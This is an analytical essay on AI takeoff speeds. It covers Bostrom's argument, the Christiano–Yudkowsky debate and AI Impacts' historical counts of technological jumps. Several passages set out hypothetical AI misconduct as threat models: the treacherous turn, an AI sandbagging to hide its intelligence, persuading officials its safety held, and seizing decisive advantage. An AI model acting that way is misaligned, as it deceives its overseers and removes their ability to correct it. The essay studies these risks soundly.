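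Some readers replied that *Superintelligence* did not need a discontinuity. They understood the book to argue only that progress will be extremely fast once AI can do everything people can. One reader did not recall Bostrom relying on a discontinuity, but was less sure whether he had mentioned one.

Bostrom did mention a discontinuity, the leap after a crucial insight, but he presented it as one possibility among several, and his equation for the rate of intelligence growth works without it. More recent statements of the case for AI risk also tend to rely on speed. *The Problem*, for example, bases its warning on the expectation that AI with human-level generality will quickly lead to superintelligence. Readers who take Bostrom to have argued for speed rather than a jump therefore have the stronger argument, though this doesn't settle whether he needed a jump to reach his conclusion.

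Much of the disagreement comes from treating "fast" and "discontinuous" as the same thing. According to the argument for an intelligence explosion, progress would be fast once AI is at least as good as people at AI research. The argument does not cover progress before that point. Christiano told an interviewer that people in AI safety roughly agreed that progress would be very fast by the time AI reached human level, and that they mainly disagreed about how much the world would already have changed.

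Bostrom's own example shows how easily a fast takeoff can come to look like a sudden one. He assumed that the AI contributes almost nothing to its own improvement before the crossover and as much as everyone else at the crossover. This creates a sharp bend in the curve. If the AI's contribution instead grows along with its capability from the start, the bend disappears:

| Doubling of capability | Bostrom's example | With the AI's own work counted throughout |
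|---|---|---|
| From an eighth to a quarter of the crossover level | 18 months | 15.3 months |
| From a quarter to a half | 18 months | 13.3 months |
| From a half to the crossover level | 18 months | 10.5 months |
| From the crossover level to twice that | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| From twice to four times | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |
| From four to eight times | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

The two versions are identical after the crossover, and both are explosive. In Bostrom's version, somebody watching the doubling times would see no change until the crossover, while in the other they would by then have more than three years of evidence that progress was speeding up.

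The case for a sudden takeoff needs a separate argument that AI will contribute almost nothing to AI research until it passes a threshold. Such a threshold is possible, and chain reactions have one, but AI research involves many different tasks, and a system could plausibly help with some of them long before it could do them all.

This also bears on the suspicion that people had kept the conclusion and replaced the reasons for it. The philosopher Will MacAskill said on a podcast that many of the most prominent people were no longer pushing Bostrom's arguments. Some readers thought this counted against the original case, because sound arguments should get refined instead of replaced. But someone who expects continuous progress can still accept that a superhuman AI would rapidly improve itself if it appeared in a world with no other advanced AI. They just expect other advanced AI to exist by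 the time it arrives.

### What each step needs

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does not always state its conclusion explicitly, so readers have reconstructed the argument in different ways. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, gives the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. This is more cautious than Adamczewski's "likely". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* breaks the argument into premises, one of which is that some superintelligent agent would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

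Four steps do most of the work, and they depend on takeoff speed to very different degrees:

| Step | Does it need a jump? | Does it need speed? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has goals that conflict with ours | No | No |
| It behaves well until it is strong enough not to | No, but a jump makes warning signs less likely | No, but speed leaves less time to act on them |
| People get only one chance to make it safe | A jump is the simplest reason to expect this | Enough speed could also do it |
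| One AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | No | Usually, together with a lead over its rivals |

**Conflicting goals.** Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that an AI could be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal. His *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that many different goals would give an AI reason to seek the same things, such as resources and better technology. Neither thesis depends on how quickly the AI became intelligent.

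Davis had a different objection to this step. An AI that could manipulate people would need to understand human morality, so he could not see why making it follow that morality would be technically difficult. MIRI answered that a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It also argued that developers might be able to leave a problem such as computer vision to an advanced AI, because they could easily check its progress. Progress on ethics would be harder to check, MIRI said, because people disagree about the answers and developers would have no way of knowing whether the AI was being honest with them.

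These are good reasons to think that understanding our values would not be enough to make an AI act on them, but they are not evidence that developers will fail to give it suitable goals. Whether developers succeed depends on how they train AI and how well they can check the results, and a slower takeoff would give them more time for both.

Bostrom's **treacherous turn** is the possibility that an AI whose goals conflict with people's would cooperate while it was weak, because misbehaving would get it switched off or changed, and would turn on people once they could no longer stop it. Good behaviour during testing would then be poor evidence of safety.

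Adamczewski objects that if capabilities rise gradually, less capable AIs should come first. Some would fail to hide their goals, and others would try to deceive people and get caught. Developers would then know about the problem before they built an AI that was good at deception.

The treacherous turn can happen without a jump in capability, because hiding a goal is much easier than taking over the world. To hide its goal, an AI may only have to do its job well and wait, so AIs could learn to do this long before any of them could win a conflict with humanity. The change in behaviour would be sudden, but only because the AI had reached the point where it expected to succeed.

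A gradual takeoff still makes the step less convincing. Before any AI could deceive people perfectly, there should be AIs that try and do it badly. These cases would help only if people noticed them, took them seriously and fixed the cause. If developers only trained an AI until it stopped getting caught, they might make it better at hiding rather than safe. Bostrom's conclusion could then hold without a sudden jump, but it would depend on people responding badly to the warning rather than on there being no warning.

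Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Bostrom assumed that the first serious mistake would be impossible to undo, and he compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. One reader who expected gradual progress preferred to compare it to children who get increasingly powerful firecrackers. They might hurt themselves with a small one, but they would learn something before they got a large one.

A sudden jump removes the small early failures that would serve as warnings, so this step depends on a jump more than the others do. Fast continuous progress can have nearly the same effect. Suppose an AI's capability doubles every month and developers need six months to understand a failure and build a remedy. By the time the remedy is ready, the AI is 64 times as capable as the one that failed, so the warning came too late to help much. The developers could pause, but whether they would depends on competition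 and politics.

Even slow progress may not guarantee a second chance. Developers may find out that an AI's goals are somewhat wrong and use it anyway, because it is useful and the problem seems minor. A remedy that works on a weak AI may fail on a strong one. Some failures might appear only when an AI has a real opportunity to take control, so people could not study them in weaker AIs.

The last possibility would fully restore Bostrom's step, but it is hard to know how seriously to take it. An AI might get real chances to seize a little power before it could seize a lot, and some AIs would probably take them. Someone who expects a continuous takeoff can still reasonably worry about this step, but needs to say which failures people could not study in advance, and why.

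**A decisive strategic advantage.** Bostrom thought that if a takeoff lasted only hours, days or weeks, two projects would almost certainly not go through it at the same time. He looked at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. Even a one-month gap could be longer than a fast takeoff.

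He also showed that one project could win without a fast takeoff. Suppose two projects each need a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and one starts six months earlier. Each takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. The leader becomes superintelligent in month 12, but the follower reaches the crossover only in month 15. Both takeoffs can be smooth, and the leader still has three months to disable its rival.

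The version of Bostrom's equation without the sharp bend gives a similar result. If two projects follow it six months apart and learn nothing from each other, the second is about two-thirds as capable as the first when the first reaches the crossover. Seventeen months later, the second project is still six months behind but is only about an eighth as capable.

This step therefore requires speed and a lasting lead, but not a jump. Hanson's objection is to the lead, because a follower does not have to repeat every step the leader took if projects copy, buy or steal one another's improvements. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought Bostrom had shown only that more people would work on a promising AI, as happens with plenty of projects, and not that one project would come to rival the rest of the world in producing useful improvements.

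But people might lose control even if no single AI beats all the others. MIRI asked readers to imagine a small community of AI scientists who are no better than human ones except that they think a million times faster. They could do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. MIRI acknowledged that they might often have to wait for experiments, since a particle accelerator takes time to build however quickly its designers think. Even so, people would find it very hard to keep up with them.

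If several companies had AI scientists far more capable than people, perhaps none of the companies would have a decisive strategic advantage over the others. But if the AIs had goals that conflicted with ours, competition between them would not necessarily protect us. Christiano and Grace worried about a future of this kind, in which human values gradually lose influence without any single AI taking over.

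## Why did Christiano expect a continuous takeoff, and what did Yudkowsky reply?

In "Takeoff speeds", an essay he posted on his blog on 24 February 2018, Christiano explained why he expected a gradual transition. Three and a half years later, after Yudkowsky had gone through the essay section by section, the two argued about it in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano reduced his case to two claims: a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. If both are true, the worse version comes first and has already changed the world a great deal by the time anyone builds the better one.

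Christiano backed this up with an argument about money. Suppose someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone else could probably have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, then made enormous profits for six months. Similarly, someone could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, then used it to seize the leader's project.

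Christiano thought this reasoning had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He said he would be pretty persuaded if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in nuclear weapons.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, was therefore a claim about the years before superintelligence. People who expected a hard takeoff thought the world just before superintelligence would look much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, while Christiano expected a world where "everything is already going crazy". He concluded that AI would affect the world more, and sooner, in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

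Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. "Sooner" is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date whether takeoff is slow or fast, but he thought the date depended on how minds improve as developers scale them up, which was part of his disagreement with Christiano. On his graph, the slow curve starts to rise only a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later.

If a hard takeoff would produce superintelligence in 2035, a slow takeoff that produced it in the same year might have huge economic effects from 2031. Yudkowsky would instead picture a slow takeoff with large effects from 2034 and superintelligence in 2040. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the first gives people a reason to expect upheaval much earlier than they otherwise would.

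### Does a slightly worse AI have slightly less impact?

Yudkowsky mostly accepted that weaker versions come first. He thought people could always look back and find a precursor, but often only in some irrelevant sense. For example, an hour before the Chicago pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower.

He mainly disputed the second claim. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability, and that an AI with 95% of the ability need not have 95% of the effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. Cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour achieves almost nothing, because design no longer delays vaccines. He also asked where to find a cryptocurrency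 that came a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions, or a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

The Amazon example is weaker than it sounds. A company slightly worse than Amazon may have few customers because people can use Amazon instead. But Christiano's claim is about a slightly worse company that arrives before any better rival exists, and that company might have done very well. The vaccine example is better because it shows that a real improvement can have no effect until someone removes a different obstacle.

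Yudkowsky's best example was a version of the treacherous turn. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but once it is certain it can hide everything, it has good reason to act. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar case in which an AI's IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. The AI believes it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, so it lies low for a year. If it also pretends to be less intelligent than it is, people will see disappointing progress during that year.

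This example requires an AI that already wants something its operators would not allow. It also concerns what the AI does with its power, while Christiano's claim was about how useful weaker AI would be. An AI that is waiting can still do profitable work, and refusing to might attract attention.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's essay treated smooth progress as the default and only asked whether the arguments against it were conclusive. He imagined a mirror-image essay that took a fast takeoff as the default and found holes in each argument for a slow one. He was right that the choice of default matters, because showing that an argument is inconclusive is a weak reply to either side. But Christiano had claimed only that technologies usually have useful precursors, so refuting him would take a count of how often technologies jump, not a handful of counterexamples.

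### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was the best argument for a jump. The two have similar brains, but only humans have built reactors and spaceships. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives a careful version of this argument, in which evolution seems to have produced a jump in the returns from intelligence, even if intelligence itself did not jump.

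The Astral Codex Ten essay converts this into AI's timescale. About seven million years separate humans from their chimpanzee-like ancestors, out of roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. AI research began in the mid-1950s, so the same fraction of its history is about one year. The comparison is forced, by the essay's own account. But if AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, and a chimpanzee-level AI were as useless as a chimpanzee, Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen.

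Christiano replied that natural selection did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science. It favors traits that help individuals reproduce, and individuals gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains enormously. It also doesn't favor skills that will only become useful to later generations. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating knowledge could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Developers want AI to be useful, so they would look for such changes from the start. He thought the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a real one, and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

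Similarly, a physics student who turns to abstract algebra after years of learning related mathematics might pick it up quickly. A graph of the student's skill in algebra would show a sudden jump, unlike a graph of their skill in physics, because they had previously been working on something other than algebra.

Yudkowsky thought the possibility of such a jump mattered more than why evolution had made it. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to produce one that could eventually master metallurgy and nuclear physics, although it had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. If small changes can have such wide effects, AI developers might also find one.

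Yudkowsky conceded that the path to generality should look at least somewhat different from evolution's when people aim for it on purpose. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was less smart and less deeply general than a chimpanzee but better at a wide variety of tasks involving text, which he called a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He still thought Christiano was arguing from ignorance by reasoning that evolution worked differently, so AI might progress differently, and therefore it would progress smoothly.

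That is a fair criticism of the last step, but Yudkowsky's concession weakens his argument considerably. GPT-3 was an AI far below human level that people could already use, and chimpanzees have no parallel to that. The comparison with apes still shows that a deeper kind of generality exists, but not that developers would find it only after they had everything else.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims. He put about 50% on the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and about 30% on the claim that developers, unlike evolution, will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable.

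He then asked why chimpanzees have so little culture, and considered three explanations:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability that it matters most | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A little culture is not very useful until an animal has other skills | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly however developers select |
| It would have been useful, but natural selection could not easily favour it | 45% | Christiano's reply works |
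| The mental skills it requires are too complex to evolve easily | 15% | Hard to say |

The second explanation has some support, since language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and listeners need a reason to trust what they hear. But Ngo pointed out that chimpanzees behave altruistically, so evolution had overcome similar obstacles before, perhaps by starting with altruism among relatives.

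Christiano's reply works only if both of Ngo's claims are true. One reader multiplied the probabilities, noted that 50% of 30% is 15%, and asked why Ngo was not 85% confident that the reply failed. Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He explained that he was evaluating a reply to an argument from an analogy, and that at each level he became less sure he was still discussing the right thing.

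Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. He leaned slightly towards thinking the monkeys would not get there more smoothly than humans did, while a commenter who defended Christiano thought they would. The result would go a long way towards settling the matter, but nobody can run the experiment, and the exchange about apes ended there. Astral Codex Ten concluded that Christiano had shown the analogy deserves little weight, which seems about right.

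### A missing insight

A jump could also come from a single crucial idea, which Christiano called "secret sauce". He replied that such jumps were uncommon in the history of technology and that AI in particular had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who expected a fast takeoff for their best historical examples.

Yudkowsky gave him several examples, including nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, transformers and AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had shocked specialists even after they had seen the first AlphaFold. Yudkowsky thought its ideas had precedents scattered around the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. The secret would then be skill at combining many parts more than one great idea, but that skill could still give a single project a large lead.

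Later in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to the subject of secrets and came closer to stating a testable rule. Christiano said that making something valuable usually takes a lot of separate work, and that the more people have already searched an area, the more confident one can be that no small idea will make a big difference. He considered this an extremely strong regularity in large industries such as semiconductors and machine learning. Yudkowsky understood him to mean that a small secret could have a big effect only if hardly anyone had been looking for it.

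Christiano applied the same rule to Go. He thought rapid progress was unsurprising because few people had spent much money on Go programs before DeepMind arrived with a large team. He guessed that a plot of playing strength against research spending would look fairly regular. By the time AI was close to transforming the world, he expected companies to have spent so much that nobody could make such rapid progress just by bringing in a large team. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected spending to grow to something like trillions, with revenues probably in the trillions too.

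Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on the market, because turning prototypes into products takes a long time. He agreed with Christiano that people would build it on purpose.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about few things that could be observed before a takeoff, and the size of the AI industry was one of them. If AI became an industry with trillions in revenue before it became uncontrollable, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about the preceding years, whatever happened afterwards. Christiano would have been wrong if a prototype took off while AI was still a small part of the economy.

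Ngo thought a jump could happen even in a crowded industry if researchers spent a long time looking in the wrong direction and overlooked a simple but powerful change. Meanwhile the rest of the technology would keep improving, so the change would have a much larger effect once someone made it. Christiano's rule predicts that this is less likely as more people search, but the rule is less reliable if they all search in the same place.

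When a reader suggested that a better algorithm might suddenly make a hard problem easy, Christiano asked for an economically significant example. He said that one example would make him at least more sympathetic to a fast takeoff, and that many would probably change his view a lot. The reader could offer only an unpublished result from a small academic field.

### A threshold of generality

Some people expected a jump once an AI became general enough to learn anything, given time. Humans seem to be past this threshold and chimpanzees below it. Christiano accepted that such a threshold might exist, but argued that if crossing it is very useful, developers will give up speed or accept higher costs to cross it early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. The first fully general AI would then be slow and unimpressive, and would improve from there.

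Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first general AI would be simpler than a chimpanzee's brain. But he didn't think this made a slow takeoff likely, because an AI has advantages that early humans lacked. It might already write code, do exact arithmetic and play Go at a superhuman level. Its developers could also give it 100 times as much computing power as soon as they saw an exciting result.

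Yudkowsky thought Christiano was asking for "a specific miracle". He argued that world output could double over four years first only if some AI was general enough to transform the economy but couldn't quickly build something better, and nobody else built a more general AI during those four years.

Christiano's argument explains why generality might come early, but not how long the AI would then take to become dangerous. Yudkowsky's objection is also incomplete, because developers could increase computing power a hundredfold at once only if they were not already using most of what they could afford. That might be true of a small research project, but probably not of the industry Christiano expected, with trillions of dollars behind it.

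Ngo's work on culture gives a reason to take thresholds seriously. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten people, on average, before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty people, and at 99% about a hundred. A modest improvement in copying, from 90% to 99%, therefore makes knowledge last ten times as long, which gives people far more chances to add to it.

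One reader objected that skills differ in difficulty. A group might become able to pass on fishing long before it could pass on house-building, so the total amount of culture could rise smoothly even if each skill had a sharp threshold. Ngo thought this was a good point, but noted that some skills are prerequisites for others, which makes reliable copying more important. AI abilities might likewise become reliable one at a time, or most of them might depend on the same underlying skill. Seeing whether many unrelated tasks became possible at the same moment would help to tell which. Yudkowsky thought this had already happened to some extent between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

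### Self-improvement

Christiano answers the argument from recursive self-improvement in the same way. He argues that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it.

Yudkowsky replied with his old example of the nuclear pile, in which the chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and keeps growing at 1.001. He thought the "before" in Christiano's argument might well mean a month before, or even an hour, while the argument required it to mean years.

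The threshold in this example is real, but crossing it does little to determine how fast the reaction grows in calendar time. At a factor of 1.001, a reaction needs about 693 rounds to double. Doubling therefore takes about half a day if each round lasts a minute, and almost two years if each lasts a day. Yudkowsky also needed a reason to expect short rounds.

In the chat, Christiano explained why he expected a slower start. He imagined that human researchers double the capability of AI in about a year, and that AI's own contribution to research grows smoothly. Once AI makes the whole field move twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Progress would explode, but it would start from the pace of human research. AI could double in ten seconds at the moment it overtook people only if it had skipped all the stages at which it was somewhat helpful. Christiano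 compared expecting such a jump to predicting that human culture would overtake biological evolution only once culture had become infinitely fast.

Yudkowsky asked exactly when in early human history intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research, since he didn't know what a graph of it would have on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires each year, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of money. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be cool to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

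Yudkowsky also asked whether an explosion would be ruled out if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano said his prediction was about the output of the whole field, including real-world delays, and would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept that output from ever doubling. He added that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing, because powerful AI would already be available to do the work.

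In programming, for example, Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming very significantly before the end. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, the programming model OpenAI had released that summer, had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything earlier, but said it was still not useful. He thought people usually build the first version of such a technology somewhat before it would be a very big deal, and that it then gradually becomes one.

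The best evidence on this point would be a record, covering several years, of how much AI speeds up AI research. If Christiano is right, the speed-up must start small and grow slowly enough for people to notice, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it could stay small until a few weeks before the end.

They had more trouble agreeing on what to bet about. Christiano said that any predictions about 2015 to 2020 he could derive from Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right. Yudkowsky thought events in those years had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than he himself had predicted. He said his more confident statements were about what happens after a takeoff is well under way, which made them hard to test beforehand. But they later recorded different forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

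### One chance in three

Christiano argued for a continuous takeoff, but Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast one about a one in three chance. He evidently also wrote a later comment under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, in which he recalled a figure of 30% and raised it to between 40% and 50%. Most of this probability was for takeoffs very close to the boundary between "slow" and "fast". His probability for much more abrupt ones had fallen below 10%.

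An example based on the same discussion shows how close to the boundary a takeoff can be. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year:

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in total since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
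| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output doubles in the last year. Over the four years before that, it grows from 101.2 to 200, or about 1.98-fold, which is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If human output also grew by one percent a year, total output would rise about 2.02-fold over those four years, and the takeoff would count as slow. The two histories would feel almost the same to anyone living through them.

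The result depends much more on how quickly AI output grows. If it quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half as much as people. Total output would then be 150, only about 1.5 times its level four years earlier, so the takeoff would clearly be fast.

Christiano's comment gives reasons to expect a slower rise than the simple sum implies. People and AI may produce more together than separately, so output would start to grow earlier. New computers and large experiments also take time and money, so doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the amount of research. However, a large fraction of AIs might work on AI research, while only a small fraction of people do. AI progress could then accelerate once AIs did the work of millions of people, long before they did the work of billions.

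He thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI would earn before it transformed the world. If that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

World output would also be hard to measure in such a period. If statisticians track the cost of a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper, a basket that used to cost $100 would cost $55. If AI makes the same half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would cost about $50. Measured this way, the economy would look much the same after two very different technological changes.

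### Could people lose control before output rises?

Yudkowsky's more basic objection to the output criterion was that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, without ever reaching the enormous rates that Christiano attributed to believers in a fast takeoff. He thought that laws and bureaucracy held growth back more than a lack of technology did. In his view, governments could already make the world much richer by opening borders and letting people build houses. He wrote that if it is illegal for people to build houses, it will be illegal for AIs too.

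In his essay, Christiano answered the point about deployment delays by arguing that current AI spreads slowly through the economy and very powerful AI would spread quickly, so AI in between should take an intermediate amount of time. Yudkowsky thought that even flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because most of them are not about language. He accepted that an early system might earn a lot of money for six months, but he didn't see how this would help anyone survive.

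In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, developed the objection without assuming a sudden end. He argued that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could easily come before output accelerates, because the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

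Replacing workers throughout the economy requires AI that is cheaper than they are, as well as new factories and products, but a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction. If its developers' safety methods had failed, the AI might only need to persuade the authorities that the methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid, rather than seize power. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI secret, so that it never reached the market.

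Kokotajlo compared this with European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and their dominance would have been very hard to reverse. World output was still roughly on its ancient trend and didn't noticeably accelerate until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the comparison, but it shows that control of the world can change hands long before growth accelerates.

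In one of his scenarios, a government and a technology company build a human-level AI so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. It is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, but too expensive to change the economy much. Economic output later doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By Christiano's criterion, this takeoff is slow, even though people lost control before the growth began.

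A takeoff can also count as fast even though people had most of the warning that a slow one was supposed to give them. This could happen if businesses need years to put new AI to use, so that output barely moves while research advances quickly. By then everyone is already alarmed, there have been plenty of smaller failures to learn from, and many projects are competing. Output then goes straight from ordinary growth to explosive growth.

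Kokotajlo wanted to define a slow takeoff directly by conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures that serve as warnings, variety among AI systems, widespread concern about the risk, progress spread over many projects, and a world that has already become strange. These conditions are much harder to measure than output, as he admitted, but they are closer to what people wanted to know when they asked about takeoff speed. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes a related distinction between how quickly AI's capabilities improve and how quickly its impact grows. His measure counts the tasks AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has used it to automate them yet.

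Kokotajlo later discussed his argument with Christiano, who still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI products would have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could put each generation to work in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind. Their disagreement depends on whether putting an AI to work across the economy takes longer than building the next one.

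## Do technologies advance in jumps, and has AI?

Christiano relied on the historical claim that a powerful technology usually has useful precursors, and Yudkowsky answered with exceptions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists their favorite cases. Christiano's include chess engines, ships and world output, which he thought had all improved steadily, and Yudkowsky's include nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo. The essay calls this "reference class tennis", since either side can always find another comparison. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried counting cases instead.

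### How AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially revised up to April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the length of bridges to deaths from syphilis. The researchers started with inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They then collected historical figures for something each invention should have improved, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day.

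To measure a jump, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the new result arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of at least a century "large", and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

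Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. They include these five:

| Event | What changed | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | The tallest structure went from 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | A short message crossed in hours instead of more than a week | About 2,100 |
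| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The crossing became about four times as fast as by the best liner | About 350 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives went from about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about 4,500 times | About 7,000 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | The warmest known superconductor went from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero | 140 |

The size of a jump depends heavily on how someone extends the old trend. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power. The figure of 7,000 years makes sense if they would have kept improving by a constant percentage. If they had instead kept gaining the same amount each century, reaching 4,500 times the power of TNT would have taken about three million years.

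The steamship *Great Eastern* is harder to classify. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of around 400 years of progress on the usual calculation. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, much like the computers in Yudkowsky's early arithmetic. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. No one built a larger ship for about forty years afterward. The same data could support Christiano's side, as a smooth trend, or Yudkowsky's, as a jumpy one.

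### Did usefulness jump?

Christiano's argument was about how useful a technology is, but many of these records measure something that mattered only indirectly. AI Impacts divided its trends by what they measured. The counts below include jumps that were not robust:

| What the trend measures | Example | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more, per trend | Trends with a jump of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
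| One feature of a product | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| A scientific or technical quantity | Brightness of the brightest light | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Anything else | Books produced in a century | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Christiano would expect this pattern, because he thought progress was smooth where people worked hard to improve what was being measured. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But the shells were small, and the gun could only hit targets as large as a city. Grace suggests that armies could have built such a gun earlier but saw no reason to.

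Even nuclear weapons did not clearly give more explosive power for the money, at least at first. But cost per ton of TNT leaves out most of what made them important in 1945, which was that one aircraft could destroy a city. The table is also weak support for Christiano because its row for how well a product does its job has only six trends.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 fits Yudkowsky's view better. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour. An ocean liner first averaged that speed in about 1909. If the Wright brothers' machine could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, which no aircraft had until 1919, so sixteen years of gradual gains in speed appeared in the transatlantic record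 all at once.

Grace describes a similar case, the first intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start very fast to go far. One that could cross the Atlantic would travel at about 7,000 knots. Anyone who followed rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted a sudden jump in the record speed for delivering a weapon across the ocean.

So progress can be gradual in every component and still have a sudden effect, as Yudkowsky argued. But people also had years of slower aircraft and shorter-range rockets to study, as Christiano would have expected. These helped with forecasting because people knew how wide the Atlantic was, but nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it can, for example, design a weapon that would let it defeat everyone else.

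Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace had not checked this pattern carefully. If it is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

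### From a count to a probability

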